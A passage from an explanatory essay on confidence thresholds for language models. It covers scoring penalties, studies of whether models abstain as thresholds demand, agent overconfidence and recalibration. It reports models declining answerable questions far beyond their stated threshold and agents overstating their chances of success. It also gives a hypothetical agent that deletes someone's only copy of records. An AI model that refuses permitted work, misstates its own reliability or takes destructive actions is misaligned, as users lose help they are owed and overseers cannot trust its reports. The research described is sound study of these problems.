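p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 and the expected score is 10p − 9. An answer with p = 0.95 gains half a point on average, and one with p = 0.8 loses a whole point. This is the cost formula from the doorway, with a benefit of 1 and a harm of 9. (For t = 0.75 the paper misprints the penalty as 2. The formula gives 3.)

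Over a whole test, the average score per question is

share answered × (accuracy − t)/(1 − t),

where accuracy is the share of the given answers that are correct. A model therefore scores above zero only if more than a share t of its answers are correct, which is a success-rate requirement with θ = t.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, without stating a confidence threshold. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 for each error it scores −0.56 and GPT-5-mini scores −0.05. A model that never answered would score 0, higher than both.

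### Whether behaviour follows the number

The same paper tested four leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. All four scored above zero at 0.5 but below zero at 0.75 and 0.9. So at the 0.9 threshold, fewer than 90% of the answers each model gave were correct. Having the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed helped at every threshold. At 0.5, it raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and Claude's from 0.14 to 0.17.

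Models can also be too cautious. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form, with thresholds from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But when GPT-4o was 80% confident in an answer, a threshold of about 46% was enough to make it as likely to abstain as to answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 25%, so a model that followed the rule would have answered every question.

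Kumaran's team also showed that confidence affects abstention in Gemma 3, an open Google model. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the model's confident answers from its unconfident ones, and they strengthened or weakened that pattern while the model worked. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed furthest toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time when pushed furthest toward high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the questions it had been declining were not much harder than the rest, and its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

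Moon's own experiment, from November 2026, distinguishes abstaining from following the threshold. It tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and eight other models with up to 32 billion parameters on 500 short factual questions. One prompt stated only the scoring rule, and the other also included an instruction to reply with just an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the share of questions the models answered.

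| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | With the extra line, t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average of the 12 small models | 76% | 80% | 81% | 7% | 9% | 8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 20% | 30% | 32% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 92% | 96% | 97% | 18% | 24% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 46% | 41% | 12% | 11% | 8% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 83% | 84% | 86% | 62% | 60% | 59% |

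The extra line changed behaviour far more than the threshold, which had almost no effect. With the rule alone, the small models answered slightly more questions at the stricter threshold. On 40% of the questions, one of them made decisions that no fixed set of beliefs could explain, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a higher one. With the extra line, a model abstained 92% of the time at t = 0.9 and almost as often at t = 0.5, so a tester who looked only at t = 0.9 might wrongly conclude that it was obeying a strict threshold.

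Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. Moon also showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it under the rule. A model following the rule would give an answer with a stated probability of 70% at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 small models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention rates on ordinary questions changed by only about three percentage points.

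Telling a model the penalty and leaving it to work out the threshold doesn't seem to help. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tried this and also asked models to state their confidence. According to Moon's summary, the rate of abstention barely changed as the penalty grew. Scores improved when the researchers applied the right threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards.

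Training has partly worked. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, which it had not seen in training, it answered 17% of questions, when it should have answered more than the 31% it answered at 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds did answer more questions at lower thresholds, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when asked to reply in a few words, it answered 93% of questions at 0.75. What it had learned depended on the wording of the prompt, which is a serious weakness in a safety rule.

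### When confidence decides what an agent does

An *agent* here is a language model that can also run programs, search or send messages through software tools. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 system called UALA that answers directly when its confidence in that answer is above a threshold chosen on a small set of test questions, and otherwise starts using tools. This treats using a tool as the cautious option, which is reasonable for a search engine, but low confidence should make an agent less willing to use a tool that makes payments.

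Such an agent also needs two confidence estimates, one for whether a tool call is warranted and one for whether its final answer is correct. The survey reports that one can be too high while the other is too low. Lowering both to correct overconfident answers could then make the agent skip tool calls it should make.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back from actions that have consequences when they should. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, and each pair consists of a task the agent should complete and a version in which it should hold back. The environments contain 541 tools, of which 246 look things up, 119 verify something and 176 commit the agent to an action. In 63% of the pairs, the agent can see the reason to hold back before it uses any tool, such as an ambiguous request. In the other 37%, the reason emerges during the task, as when a tool fails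 or two pieces of evidence conflict. A program checks the log for committing calls, and a language model judges the agent's written reply. A designer applying a threshold rule can use the same division of tools, demanding high confidence for the 176 committing tools and letting the agent use the others freely. But the benchmark tests whether an agent notices a reason to stop, which is a different skill from comparing a probability with θ.

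### What overconfidence does to the rule

Suppose a user sets θ = 0.95 and the model gives answers it rates at 0.95, but only 80% of them are correct. The penalty for a wrong answer at t = 0.95 is 19, so each answer scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 19 = −3 on average, even though the model has followed the instruction. Zamir and Moses's theorem about average belief does not rule this out, because a language model's confidence need not come from conditioning an accurate prior.

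Measured gaps are often larger than this. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their probability of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. If such an agent gave every task a 77% chance of success, it would attempt all of them under a 75% threshold and fail 78% of them. Reviewing finished work didn't reliably improve the estimates, and those made beforehand tended to distinguish successes from failures better. Estimates were best calibrated when the prompt told the agent to look for bugs.

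In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before taking any action. On the easier of two benchmarks, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success fell, so a fixed threshold protects less on harder tasks.

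### Correcting the numbers on held-out data

Overconfident estimates can still be useful for ranking. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found this for three ways of asking agents how sure they are. *Recalibration* replaces the estimates but keeps their ranking. An engineer collects questions with known answers that were not used in training, records the model's confidence and whether it was right, and fits a function that maps confidence to the share of answers that were right. If answers rated 0.95 were right 80% of the time, the function turns 0.95 into 0.80, and those answers no longer pass a threshold of 0.95.

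*Temperature scaling* does this by dividing the scores from which the model computes its probabilities by a single constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on the held-out questions. Kumaran and colleagues used 1,000 such questions and found a constant of 4.1 for GPT-4o. With two options, dividing by 4.1 turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.75. *Isotonic regression* is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never falls as the original confidence rises.

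Moon had an ordinary program, rather than the model, decide whether to release each answer. The model always answered, and then said in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct. Moon used isotonic regression to recalibrate the probability the model gave to "true", and the program released the answer only if the recalibrated probability exceeded t. The table shows averages for the 12 small models.

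| t | Answered, model decides (extra line) | Wrong among these | Answered, program decides | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 18% | 46% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 19% | 4% | 11% |

When the program decides whether to answer, the share of questions answered and the error rate both fall as t rises. At t = 0.9 the error rate is close to the permitted 10%, but only 4% of the questions get an answer. When the model decides, the error rate at that threshold is nearly twice as high. Recalibration can't separate right from wrong answers that have the same confidence, so if a model's most confident answers are right only 90% of the time, accurate recalibration with θ = 0.95 blocks every answer.

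The correction also needs enough labelled data. For OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, the program scored −0.887 with the original numbers, −0.042 after recalibration on 100 questions, 0.023 with 200 and 0.036 with 2,540. Always abstaining scores zero, so the program recalibrated on 100 questions did worse than it would have by never answering.

A larger problem is that the correction is specific to the questions used to fit it. Moon fitted the curve on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and applied it to PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. At t = 0.75 the program released 29% of the answers and scored below zero, so more than a quarter of the released answers were wrong. A curve fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was too cautious, but did no such damage. The robot with the wrong prior for its building has the same problem. An engineer who moves a model to new tasks needs new labelled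 examples to have a measured basis for the threshold.

Another approach is to train the agent's stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents for confidence that matched the outcome of household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agents' estimates improved without lowering their success rate, but they learned only which tasks they would fail and couldn't tell which attempts at a given task would fail. Suppose an agent completes a task in half its attempts and states a confidence of 0.5 every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of θ = 0.9 it never attempts the task, even though half the attempts would have succeeded.

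### A correct answer is not a safe action

In all these experiments, the probability concerns being correct or completing a task, whereas the belief requirement concerns safety. An agent can do what it expected to do and still cause harm. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space may be 99% confident that its command will delete a certain folder, and be right, when the folder held the only copy of somebody's records. An agent can also be wrong without harming anybody, as when it gives a wrong answer to a quiz question.

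Some errors also do more harm than others. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing a meaning for an acronym with misstating how many people a lift can carry, and add that overstating the lift's limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student. A single penalty of 9 applies equally to all these errors. In their 2025 paper, they acknowledge that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and the users. The scoring rule also always scores abstention as zero, although someone who asks what to do about a swallowed poison may come to harm if the model declines to answer.

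To apply the belief requirement, a designer would have to ask the model for the probability that an action does no harm, and calibrate that number separately. Serious harms are rare, so this takes far more data than calibrating quiz answers. To show with 95% confidence that actions above the threshold are safe at least 99.9% of the time, a tester would need to see about 3,000 such actions in a row without harm, drawn from the same kind of work the agent will do.
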